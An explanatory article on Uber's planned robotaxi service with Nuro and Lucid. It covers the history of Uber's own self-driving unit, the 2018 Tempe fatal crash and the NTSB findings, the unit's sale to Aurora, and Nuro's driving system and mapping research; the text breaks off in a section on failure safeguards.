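# Uber's investment in Nuro and the planned Houston robotaxi service with Lucid

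## What a robotaxi service needs and who supplies it here

Uber, the American ride-hailing company, is preparing a robotaxi service with Nuro, which develops self-driving systems, and Lucid, which makes electric cars. A robotaxi is a car intended to carry paying passengers with no human driver. On 3 June 2026, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Uber's commitment to Nuro was close to $500 million (*Uber's commitment to self-driving startup Nuro is close to $500 million*). On 17 June, Uber, Nuro, and Lucid announced that their service would reach Houston in mid-2027, after launching first in the San Francisco Bay Area.

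Uber has committed $500 million to Nuro, meaning it has promised the money but not necessarily paid it. Uber built up this commitment over time and did not pay Nuro $500 million in June, although Vimal (2026), writing for the trade site Just Auto, described Uber as already channelling the money into the company. Part of the commitment consists of milestone payments, which Uber releases only when Nuro meets an agreed technical or commercial target. Uber's separate planned investment in Lucid also totals $500 million after an increase in April 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi*.

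### The parts of the service

To take a robotaxi, a passenger requests a car in an app, and a ride-hailing network matches the request with a vehicle, sets the fare and takes the payment. The driving system, meaning the sensors, computer and software that replace the driver, takes the car to the passenger and then to the destination. If the system cannot interpret something on the road, such as an unusual closure, a person in a remote centre can send it advice. Between trips the car goes to a depot, where staff charge, clean, repair and park it. The service also needs an owner who buys the car and loses money whenever it stands idle.

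In ordinary ride-hailing, Uber runs only the network. The driver supplies the car, drives it, refuels it, cleans it and decides what to do when a street is blocked. Without a driver, some company has to do each of these jobs. Lucid, Nuro and Uber divided the work in an agreement they announced in July 2025, and they kept the same division in the Houston plan. Waymo, the leader of the American industry and a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has a different arrangement.

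| Part | Uber's service with Lucid and Nuro | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Lucid | Other carmakers |
| Driving system | Nuro | Waymo |
| Ride-hailing network | Uber only | Waymo's own app; Uber's app in Austin and Atlanta |
| Ownership of the cars | Uber and its fleet partners | Waymo |
| Depots | Uber and its fleet partners | Waymo and operating partners |
| Remote assistance | Nuro's staff support its vehicles now; no company named for the public service | Waymo, partly through contractors |

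The Gravity robotaxi is Lucid's Gravity electric SUV fitted with the Nuro Driver for use on Uber's network. The Nuro Driver, which Nuro supplies for other companies' vehicles, consists of software, sensors and a computer. The sensors are cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and a "halo" on the car's roof gives them a clear view. The computer is Nvidia's Drive AGX Thor, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*. Lucid installs the hardware on its assembly line, and the car receives Nuro's software later, when Uber commissions it.

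Lucid supplies the Gravity, which has redundant electrical and control systems. These matter more in a robotaxi than in a private car because, with nobody at the wheel, the car needs another way to brake and steer if a component fails. The Gravity also has an estimated range of 450 miles, so it should spend less of the day charging. Nuro leads the work on the safety case, a structured argument that the car will operate safely, supported by evidence from simulation, closed courses and supervised driving on public roads.

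Uber supplies the passengers, who will be able to book a Gravity robotaxi only through its platform. That platform handled an average of 34 million trips a day in July 2025, including deliveries. Uber is also designing what passengers see and use in the cabin, although Nuro supplies the display of what the driving system is doing.

Owning cars will be the bigger change for Uber. It will share ownership and operations with fleet partners, companies that own or run robotaxis for it. Running them includes charging, cleaning and repair. This work requires depots, and Uber has already secured a 50,000-square-foot one in Houston.

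The companies have disclosed least about remote assistance. A remote assistant answers a question or suggests a path while the driving system on board stays in control, unlike in remote driving, where a person steers and brakes from a distance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the job at the driverless-truck developer Aurora to that of a dispatcher who passes information to a human driver. Nuro described a similar arrangement in its own letter of March 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating the practice. Its assistants work from centres in the United States and do not drive the cars, and Nuro designed its system to override any input that could create a risk.

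Neither the July 2025 announcement nor the Houston one specifies who will do this work for the public service. Nuro is the obvious candidate because it already employs people to do it. But Uber is designing the passenger support, so staff from both companies may well be involved when a car stops with a worried passenger inside.

All seven developers that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned, including Nuro, refused to say how often their cars need remote help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The frequency matters for cost, because a service that needs one assistant for every few cars saves much less than a whole driver's wage per car. It also matters for safety. Markey's staff cite a case in which federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

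Nuro gave no staffing number, but Waymo reported in its February 2026 letter to Markey that it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. That is roughly one assistant for every 43 cars, or somewhat fewer cars per assistant if part of the fleet is parked. Waymo also said its system resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers.

Waymo develops its own driving system and takes bookings in its own app, which anyone in Dallas, for example, can now download to hail a driverless car (Waymo, 2026). But it relies on contractors for its overseas assistants and on partners for some of its local operations, and passengers in Austin and Atlanta book its cars through Uber. In Austin, passengers can set a preference for a self-driving car but may not get one, because Uber's network also sends human drivers (Fortune, 2025). Maxwell (2026)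 reports that Waymo plans to end the arrangement and open its own app in both cities in January 2028.

Waymo provided 400,000 paid trips a week in early 2026, or about 57,000 a day, a tiny fraction of Uber's traffic. But Waymo has far more driving experience than Nuro. Nuro told Markey that it had driven 1.7 million autonomous miles on public roads in its whole history, with no incident in which it was at fault. Waymo's cars were covering more than 4 million driverless miles every week. Nuro's record is good, but serious crashes are rare even for human drivers, so 1.7 million miles is too short a distance to reveal much about them.

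Dividing the work spares Uber the cost of developing a driving system, and in principle Uber could change suppliers. But it also ties Uber's timetable to both companies', because the service cannot earn money until Lucid has supplied the Gravity SUVs and Nuro has shown that they drive safely by themselves.

### Level 4 and the levels below it

Nuro calls its system Level 4. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines these levels, which run from zero to five and differ in how much of the driving they leave to a human.

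At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of traffic jam assist, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead on a crowded freeway. The driver has to watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over, with or without warning.

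At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, including avoiding crashes, but a person must be available to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set limits of place and conditions and needs no human to take over. *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 4 in the same way. *Automated Vehicles for Safety*, an archived NHTSA page, adds that the human need not pay attention at Level 4. Level 5 would remove the limits on place and conditions.

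The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is the valuable one for a taxi business. A Level 3 taxi would still need someone on board who was able and ready to drive, which in practice means a paid driver. A Level 4 car has to handle problems itself. For instance, if a Nuro car completely loses its connection to the remote centre, its programming brings it to a safe state.

The term "Level 4" can mislead people about where a car can drive and how well it drives. Its operating limits can be narrow. California's permit for Nuro's tests without a safety operator covers two counties and speeds up to 45 mph, Electrek reported. The level describes what the developer has designed the system to do, so a prototype with a person ready at the wheel can count as Level 4. Testing must establish whether the system drives well enough to do without that person.

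### From supervised tests to paid rides

A robotaxi project's progress is easier to judge if you know who is allowed to ride and whether the car has a safety operator, a person in the driver's seat of a test car who can take control. News stories often mention only one of these facts.

Uber's project began its road tests with human drivers. The first test cars arrived in September 2025, and people were still driving them manually a month later, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Taking on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid, Nuro Robotaxis* (2025). Tests with the system driving and an operator supervising began in December 2025, according to Chowdhry (2026) in *Lucid, Nuro, And Uber Unveil Global Robotaxi, Begin Autonomous Road Testing*. The test fleet had grown to nearly 100 vehicles by June 2026, but the public service will use separate cars.

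In April 2026, selected Uber employees began ordering rides in these cars through the Uber app, with a safety operator still at the wheel. These rides test booking, pick-up and drop-off as well as driving, but they do not show that the car can drive without an operator.

Uber and its partners announced on 24 November 2026 that they had begun driverless testing, which means testing on public roads with no safety operator in the car, in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. It is not yet a public service. EVMagz reported that when California first approved such tests, Nuro could carry passengers with an operator aboard or send cars out empty, but could not carry passengers without an operator or charge fares.

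The companies intend employees to be among the first to ride in the driverless cars, in the coming months. "Employee rides" can therefore mean either the supervised trips that began in April or these later driverless trips, which are a much harder test. Paid public service comes last. In June the companies expected to start it in the Bay Area before the end of 2026, but by November the expected date had moved to the first quarter of 2027.

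Other developers have taken the steps in a different order. Motional opened its Las Vegas robotaxis to Uber's customers during a supervised phase and planned to go "rider-only" later in the year. A robotaxi service that has "launched" may therefore still have someone at the wheel.

### Main events, 2015 to December 2026

- **2015:** Uber sets up a self-driving research centre in Pittsburgh.
- **December 2016:** Uber puts self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without a permit; California orders them off.
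- **March 2018:** An Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.
- **2020:** Uber sells its self-driving team, as recalled in Engadget's *Uber and Lucid's robotaxis will debut in the Bay Area in 2026*.
- **September 2024:** Nuro turns from delivery robots to licensing its driving system.
- **March 2025:** Waymo's cars become available through Uber's app in Austin.
- **July 2025:** Lucid, Nuro and Uber announce their agreement, for at least 20,000 cars.
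- **October 2025:** Uber names the Bay Area as the first market.
- **December 2025:** Supervised autonomous tests of the Gravity robotaxi begin on public roads.
- **January 2026:** The partners unveil the version of the car that they intend to produce.
- **April 2026:** Uber employees begin supervised rides; the planned fleet grows to at least 35,000 cars.
- **3 June 2026:** Reuters reports Uber's commitment of nearly $500 million to Nuro.
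- **17 June 2026:** The partners name Houston as their second market, for mid-2027.
- **24 November 2026:** The partners announce driverless testing in the Bay Area.
- **December 2026:** The service is not yet open to the public; the target is the first quarter of 2027.

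## Uber's own self-driving programme, its fatal crash and its sale, 2015 to 2020

Uber now leaves the driving system to Nuro, but from 2015 to 2020 it tried to build its own. Travis Kalanick, the co-founder who then ran the company, once called autonomous vehicles "existential" to Uber, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019). Tech Wire Asia's *From AVs to contactless deliveries* describes a fear that if another company got driverless cars working first, passengers might no longer need taxis with human drivers, the only kind Uber had. A competitor with no drivers to pay could also undercut Uber's fares. Kalanick believed that Uber could avoid this by developing driverless cars first.

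Uber set up its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) in Pittsburgh in 2015. The group began with 40 researchers and had about 1,000 staff by April 2019, according to VentureBeat's *Uber's 250 autonomous cars have driven millions of miles*. Some of the first recruits were academics. One of them, Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University, later left to co-found Aurora, which eventually bought ATG, according to Chapman and Hull's *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (2020).

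Uber's research spending on self-driving and other projects, such as flying cars, rose from $230 million in 2016 to $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018, according to Carrier Management (2019). By April 2019 ATG had built more than 250 self-driving vehicles.

By then Uber's leaders expected a slower shift to driverless cars. Dara Khosrowshahi had replaced Kalanick as chief executive, and in its IPO prospectus the company predicted a "long period of hybrid autonomy", in which driverless cars would take over one kind of trip at a time while human drivers continued to serve most customers. Stratechery's *Uber Questions* judged this the strongest part of the prospectus. The prediction also weakened Kalanick's argument for building a driving system in-house. If driverless cars could handle only some trips, their owners would still want access to a network that could cover the rest, and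 Uber already had one.

### The Waymo suit

Uber's hurry to catch up led to a lawsuit. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, left to found a startup. Uber bought it less than a year later and put him in charge of its own self-driving work. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, sued Uber in 2017. According to KQED, Waymo alleged that Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 files before leaving Google. The dispute centred on the design of Uber's lidar.

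The trial opened in San Francisco on 5 February 2018, and the companies settled four days later, just before the fifth day of the hearing (Korosec, 2018, *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet's Waymo Unit*). Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares and promised not to use Waymo's trade secrets in its own technology. The settlement is usually valued at about $245 million, which assumes that Uber was worth $72 billion (Axios, 2018, *Stunner*). At the price SoftBank had just paid for Uber shares, the stake was worth $184 million, according to IndustryWeek.

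Waymo had first asked for $1 billion in cash, so the settlement was fairly favourable to Uber. Morris (2018) reported in *Uber's Waymo Settlement Seen as a Win for New CEO* that industry observers described the result as close to the best Uber could have hoped for. Even at the higher valuation, the shares cost Uber only about half of what it spent on research that year. But ATG had already lost its leading engineer because of the dispute, and KQED's source at Uber expected the company might have to modify its lidar. Uber never admitted to the theft and, in a statement quoted in PLI's *Uber to Pay Waymo $245 million to Settle Dispute*, denied that any trade secrets had reached it from Waymo.

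### The crash in Tempe

Five weeks after the settlement, on the night of 18 March 2018, one of ATG's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue where there was no crosswalk. The road was dry and had working street lights. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, with a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. It had no passengers, because ATG had stopped carrying them in test cars four months earlier.

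The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Investigators used the car's data to reconstruct how the software interpreted Herzberg as she walked from the central median towards the car's lane.

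| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's prediction and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
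| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path; too late to steer around; a one-second delay on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
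| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The car's sensors first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the impact. The car slowed slightly in the last few seconds because it was approaching a planned right turn, not in response to her.

The software failed to predict where she would go. It labelled each object, then assigned it a likely goal based on the label. For example, the usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the object as new. An "unknown object" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

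Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. A record of her positions would have shown this, but the software kept losing that record because its label for her kept changing. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and even that label might not have been enough by itself. ATG had not programmed the software to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only if it continuously recognised someone as a pedestrian and measured their movement. Yet ATG's safety operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

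The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then delayed braking for one second. ATG had designed this delay because it worried that a car might brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. The delay applied when avoiding a collision required braking at more than about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the safety operator could take over. The system did not warn the operator that the delay had begun.

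After the delay, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. If it was too late for that, as in Tempe, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. ATG had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and investigators could not tell whether the gentle slowdown had started.

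Volvo had equipped the car with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. ATG switched this off whenever its self-driving system was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system switched on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course, where a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

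Records from a streaming service showed that Vasquez's account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds after. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using ATG's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time.

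The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash. The car's video suggests that no one could have stopped in time, since she appears out of the dark only about two seconds before impact, but the camera made the road look darker than it was. When police repeated the approach at night, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away.

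### The Board's findings and the court cases

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Most of the contributing factors it listed concerned Uber: poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of safety operators, and no adequate measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. The Board attributed these to an inadequate safety culture at ATG. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

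Uber's self-driving unit, ATG, had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. A new tablet had made the second person's note-taking easier, but that person had also helped watch the road. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet.

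Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG caught 18 operators breaking its policy on phone use and dismissed nine of them. Cameras recorded the operators in every test car, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

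These omissions look worse in light of the Board's research review, which found that people are very bad at watching for rare failures and get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. ATG relied mainly on the operator to catch failures in an unfinished system, yet it had removed the second operator, disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and hardly checked whether the remaining operator was watching. Nuro's current driverless tests cannot rely on a person in this way.

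The legal outcomes for Uber and the operator were very different. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Meyer, 2019). Prosecutors in Yavapai County took over the criminal case because of a potential conflict of interest in the county where Herzberg died (WAMC, *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car*, 2019). In a letter of 4 March 2019, the county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Jones Day (2019) reported that the office gave no reasons. The decision came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, whose findings do not determine legal liability.

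The county attorney also recommended that police investigate Vasquez further (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*). Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

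*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably have responded in an instant. This is a fair objection to relying on safety operators in general, but a weaker defence of Vasquez, who would have had several seconds to respond if she had been watching the road.

### Did the crash end the programme?

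Uber announced the sale of ATG on 7 December 2020, more than two and a half years after Herzberg's death, and spent much of the time in between trying to make the programme work. Many short histories nonetheless treat the crash as the end of Uber's self-driving work. Carscoops, for instance, wrote in its coverage of the Nuro investment that the crash "pushed Uber out of the self-driving business".

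ATG stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended ATG's permission to test there a week later, and ATG closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. On 20 December 2018 it resumed testing in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car. It now left Volvo's emergency braking on and had removed the one-second delay. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. In ATG's own simulation, this version began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg.

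Uber also hired safety managers and told the NTSB in May 2019 that its new safety management system would take four to five years to complete, so it was probably not preparing to leave the business at that point.

Investors were also still willing to fund ATG after the crash. In 2019 Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund together invested $1 billion in the unit. The deal valued it at $7.25 billion, according to *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber's Advanced Technologies Group* (2020), published by Debevoise & Plimpton, the law firm that represented Toyota.

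By late 2020, ATG was spending about $500 million a year and would have run out of money by the end of 2021, according to Chapman and Hull's sources. To keep it going, Uber would have had to find new investors or use its own cash. Several Uber shareholders, including SoftBank and the venture capital firm Benchmark, had spent months privately urging Khosrowshahi to reconsider self-driving.

The pandemic made that pressure much harder to resist. Uber's ride bookings in the last quarter of 2020 were worth half as much as a year earlier, and the company lost $6.8 billion that year, according to its results. It had lost even more in 2019, before the pandemic. Uber was also promising to become profitable in 2021 on adjusted EBITDA, a measure that leaves out costs such as interest, tax and stock-based pay. On that measure, ATG and Uber's other technology projects lost $72 million in the fourth quarter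 of 2020, down from $130 million a year earlier, but they still had little prospect of earning money soon.

Uber disposed of other expensive projects in the same year. It passed its Jump electric bicycles to the scooter company Lime and its flying-taxi unit, Elevate, to Joby Aviation. Neither disposal was related to the Tempe crash. In Uber's *Q4 2020 Earnings Call* (2021), Khosrowshahi called the businesses Uber had shed that year "non-core operations" and said that selling them, together with other savings, had cut annual losses by more than $1 billion. Under Kalanick, Uber had treated self-driving as a matter of survival, but Khosrowshahi now grouped it with bicycles and flying taxis.

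Slow technical progress, which also affected companies that had not had a fatal crash, made the decision easier. Chapman and Hull wrote that companies across the industry were finding that even basic self-driving cars would need far more time and money than expected.

Still, the crash did lasting damage to the programme. It kept ATG's cars from driving themselves on public roads for nine months. When the NTSB finished its report in late 2019, ATG was still limiting its autonomous road tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Before the crash, it had tested in five places at up to 45 mph. A city taxi is hard to develop on a one-mile loop, so the crash probably caused some of the slow progress that worried investors in 2020. But Uber's finances better explain why it sold the unit, and why it did so that year.

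### What Uber gave and got in the sale

Uber sold ATG to Aurora and also invested $400 million in the company. In return, Uber expected to own about 26% of the enlarged company, according to its *Form 8-K* (2020), a filing with the US securities regulator. Including the shares going to ATG's other investors and to employees who stayed on, the total came to about 40%. Khosrowshahi took a seat on Aurora's board.

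Chapman and Hull reported that the deal valued Aurora at $10 billion. At that price, $400 million would buy 4% of the company, so most of Uber's stake was payment for ATG. ATG was the larger organisation, with about 1,200 employees to Aurora's 600.

The price was far below the previous year's $7.25 billion. Reuters valued ATG at $4 billion in the deal, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). That figure equals 40% of $10 billion. If Reuters calculated it that way, it includes the shares that Uber bought with its own cash, and ATG itself was worth nearer $3.6 billion. ATG's owners were paid in shares of a private company rather than in cash.

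The deal closed in January 2021, and for a while those shares looked like a good trade. For the fourth quarter of 2021, Uber reported an unrealised net pre-tax gain of $1.4 billion on its shareholdings, mainly because its stakes in Aurora and the Southeast Asian company Grab had risen in value.

Uber also obtained an agreement to work with Aurora on putting self-driving vehicles on its ride-hailing network. The main change in strategy was that Uber would no longer pay for all the research or employ the engineers. Instead, it would offer another company access to its passengers in return for access to that company's driving system, and hold shares in case the company became valuable. Its later deal with Nuro is much the same.

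When Uber gave up the research, it also gave up control over what the engineers worked on first. On the day Aurora announced the acquisition, it said its first product would be a driverless truck. Khosrowshahi looked forward to having Aurora's system on Uber's network "in the years ahead". In September 2026 Aurora set a goal of 30,000 driverless trucks for 2030, and Uber had to turn to other companies for robotaxis.

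## Nuro's change from delivery robots to driving systems for other companies' cars

When Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, Nuro was building small electric vehicles without seats to deliver groceries. Dave Ferguson and Jiajun Zhu had founded the company in 2016 after working on self-driving cars at Google. They wanted to replace shopping trips rather than taxi rides. Shopping made up 20% of Americans' trips and other errands made up 23%, according to survey figures cited by Smart Cities Dive.

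### Delivery vehicles without seats

Carrying only goods made the safety problem easier. In *Self-driving delivery startup Nuro releases its voluntary safety report*, Hawkins quoted Nuro's argument that a vehicle with no occupants could be lighter and slower than a passenger car. Nuro's vehicle was narrower than a sedan and went no faster than 25 mph, so it would do less damage if it hit someone, and it had no occupants to injure. A remote operator could step in when the vehicle met something it could not handle, such as a partial road closure.

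Federal rules assumed that a vehicle had a driver, so even low-speed vehicles needed mirrors, a windshield of approved glass and a rear view that met a set standard. In February 2020, NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, granted Nuro's request to exempt its R2 model from these three requirements for two years. It was the first exemption of its kind, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA grants Nuro petition for temporary exemption* (2020). Supply Chain Dive reported that it covered 5,000 vehicles.

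The US Department of Transportation granted Nuro's exemption on two legal grounds. The exemption would make it easier to develop or evaluate a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety, and the standard would otherwise keep off the market a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complied. The exemption excused Nuro from fitting equipment that only a driver would use. It was not an assessment of how well the vehicle drove itself, and it has little bearing on the Gravity robotaxi, which has a windshield, mirrors and a steering wheel.

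California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Nuro the first deployment permit it granted, according to Nuro's safety page. Unlike a testing permit, a deployment permit allows commercial service. In 2024, Nuro also received permission to run driverless tests in four California cities, according to NVIDIA's *Ready to Roll*.

Investors valued Nuro at a peak of $8.6 billion when it raised $600 million, according to the investment research site Sacra. By March 2026 it had raised about $2.34 billion over seven rounds, according to *Nuro*, an unofficial technical compilation (kvynlim, 2026).

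### Why Nuro stopped making vehicles

Nuro was paying to develop a driving system, design a vehicle and run a delivery service all at once. It laid off staff in November 2022 and again in May 2023. According to kvynlim, its headcount fell from a peak of about 1,400 in late 2022 to about 1,009 in January 2026. Nuro also paused its next delivery vehicle, the R3, which it had designed to reach 45 mph.

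In February 2024 Nuro was still working with the chip designer Arm on its third generation of delivery vehicles, according to a copy of its Wikipedia article on wikwiand-revamp. Seven months later it announced that it would license its driving system instead. It offered the system, with software tools for developing and testing it, to ride-hailing companies, delivery companies and makers of privately owned cars, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Nuro Expands Autonomous Technology Leadership with a New Business Model* (2024). In 2025 it raised another $203 million at a valuation of $6 billion, well below its peak.

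Tilo Schwarz, Nuro's head of autonomy, gave a technical reason for the change in an interview with Dickmann (2026) for the industry newsletter Driving Vision News. Schwarz said that when a company designs its vehicle and software together, the software can become so tied to that vehicle that it is hard to reuse. This explanation is plausible because Nuro's delivery vehicles had sensors, a shape and a top speed that no carmaker's products shared, although it also suits Nuro's current business of selling portable software.

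The commercial argument for licensing is that Nuro can sell the same software to several companies without paying for the cars. Andrew Chapin, Nuro's chief operating officer, expects the industry to develop like the smartphone market, where a few companies supply the software for most manufacturers, according to Browning (2026) in *Nuro's bet on becoming the "Android" for autonomous vehicles*. For now, the comparison overstates Nuro's position, because many manufacturers sell Android phones, while Nuro's most important test as a supplier is a single service with one carmaker and one ride-hailing company.

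### How the Nuro Driver works

The Nuro Driver has to use sensor data to control the steering, brakes and motor many times a second. Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked van from behind. In the perception stage, the software detects the cyclist and the van and works out where they are and how they are moving. It then predicts that the cyclist will swing out to pass the van. The planning stage uses that prediction to choose the car's path and speed, perhaps slowing down to leave room. Finally, the control stage converts the plan into commands to the car.

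Nuro used to run many small perception models, each with its own task and selection of sensors. Nuro's *Unified Perception Model* (2024) gives two reasons for combining them. The small models were repeating each other's early processing of the same data, and a task with few labelled examples could benefit from what a shared model had learned from other tasks.

It is less clear how much of the driving is learned end to end. An end-to-end model learns from examples to turn sensor data into driving decisions, without engineers writing a rule for each situation. Nuro describes an end-to-end model combined with "reliable safeguards" on its product page. Schwarz called the design a hybrid and rejected a pure end-to-end "black box".

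Schwarz gives the example of a police officer waving traffic through as something better learned than programmed, because nobody could write a rule for every possible gesture. But the Nuro Driver also produces a list of objects, with a type and a track (a record of movement) for each. Engineers can then measure whether it detects a particular object in rain at a given distance, which would be much harder if the model produced only a steering angle. The list also helps investigators after a crash. The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash because Uber's software had kept this kind of record.

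The system then checks the learned model's output against rules meant to stop the car from getting too close to pedestrians or other vehicles, or from breaking traffic laws. Ferguson called this "sanity checking" in an interview that techyes republished from The Verge.

These checks are valuable, but they depend on perception. A rule that keeps the car several feet from every pedestrian cannot protect one the software has missed, and it may measure the distance to the wrong place if the software has misjudged where someone is walking. Nuro's safety therefore depends heavily on how often its perception fails, and its published figures do not establish that rate.

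Nuro (2024) reported in its second-quarter release notes that retraining had improved performance by 50% on a set of "unprotected" manoeuvres, such as turning across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, and by 30% on a set involving pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Nuro used its own test sets, and a 50% improvement is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system failed before.

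According to Schwarz, Nuro divides driving into types of situation, such as merging or yielding, and sets requirements for each based on traffic law and how it expects the car to behave. It then tests on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation. Recorded driving includes plenty of ordinary lane changes, but near-crashes are too rare and dangerous to collect that way, so engineers reconstruct or simulate them. They also deliberately create faults, such as by cutting off a sensor's data in simulation.

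Schwarz said that by the time a car is on the road, it should meet new examples of known situations but no new types of situation, because the list should be complete. This aim is sensible but hard to verify, because Nuro's engineers can check their system against every item on the list and still not know what they left off. Uber's engineers, for instance, had overlooked jaywalkers.

### Stored maps and rebuilt roads

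Nuro's best-documented technical work concerns maps. A high-definition (HD) map records kerbs, lane lines, stop signs and traffic signals, often to within centimetres. It gives the car the layout of a junction before its sensors can detect all of it. The difficulty is the labour of building and maintaining these maps, which Bateman, Xu and colleagues (2024), all Nuro engineers, called a large barrier to deploying autonomous vehicles.

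A companion article, *Exploring HD Mapping that Scales* (2024), compares three approaches to mapping. In the first, a company pays people to label everything and repair the map when cars detect a change. This works because most road features stay the same for months or years, but it is slow and may never pay for itself in areas with little traffic. In the second, the car draws its own map as it drives, which is cheaper, but its sensors cannot see behind a truck or far beyond the next junction. The third gives a model both an old map and live sensor data, and trains it to determine which to rely on.

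Training such a model requires many examples of maps that no longer match the road. Real examples are rare, so researchers have made artificial ones by altering correct maps. Nuro had an unusual advantage because it had kept its outdated maps along with the corrected versions. Its engineers could train a model on artificial changes and then test it on real ones.

The old map helped overall. For small changes, such as a slightly altered kerb, the model was at least as accurate as the stored map. For large ones, such as a rebuilt intersection or a new median, it often failed to reject the old map or made confused predictions. Bateman and colleagues suggested that the stored map had been right so often in training that the model relied on it over what the sensors could plainly detect.

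This result is useful, and Nuro deserves credit for publishing a failure, but it is also a reason to be careful with the company's later descriptions. On its product page, Nuro describes a newer system that combines live perception with "low-cost map priors", meaning cheaper stored maps that need not be perfect, and says it responds to changing road conditions in real time. The engineers may well have fixed the problem since 2024, but the product page offers no test of the fix comparable to the published experiment.

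### What happens when something fails

A car with no operator needs a way to handle its own faults. Nuro describes two safeguards on its technology page: traditional checks on the AI and a "backup parallel autonomy stack", which is a second driving system that runs alongside the first.

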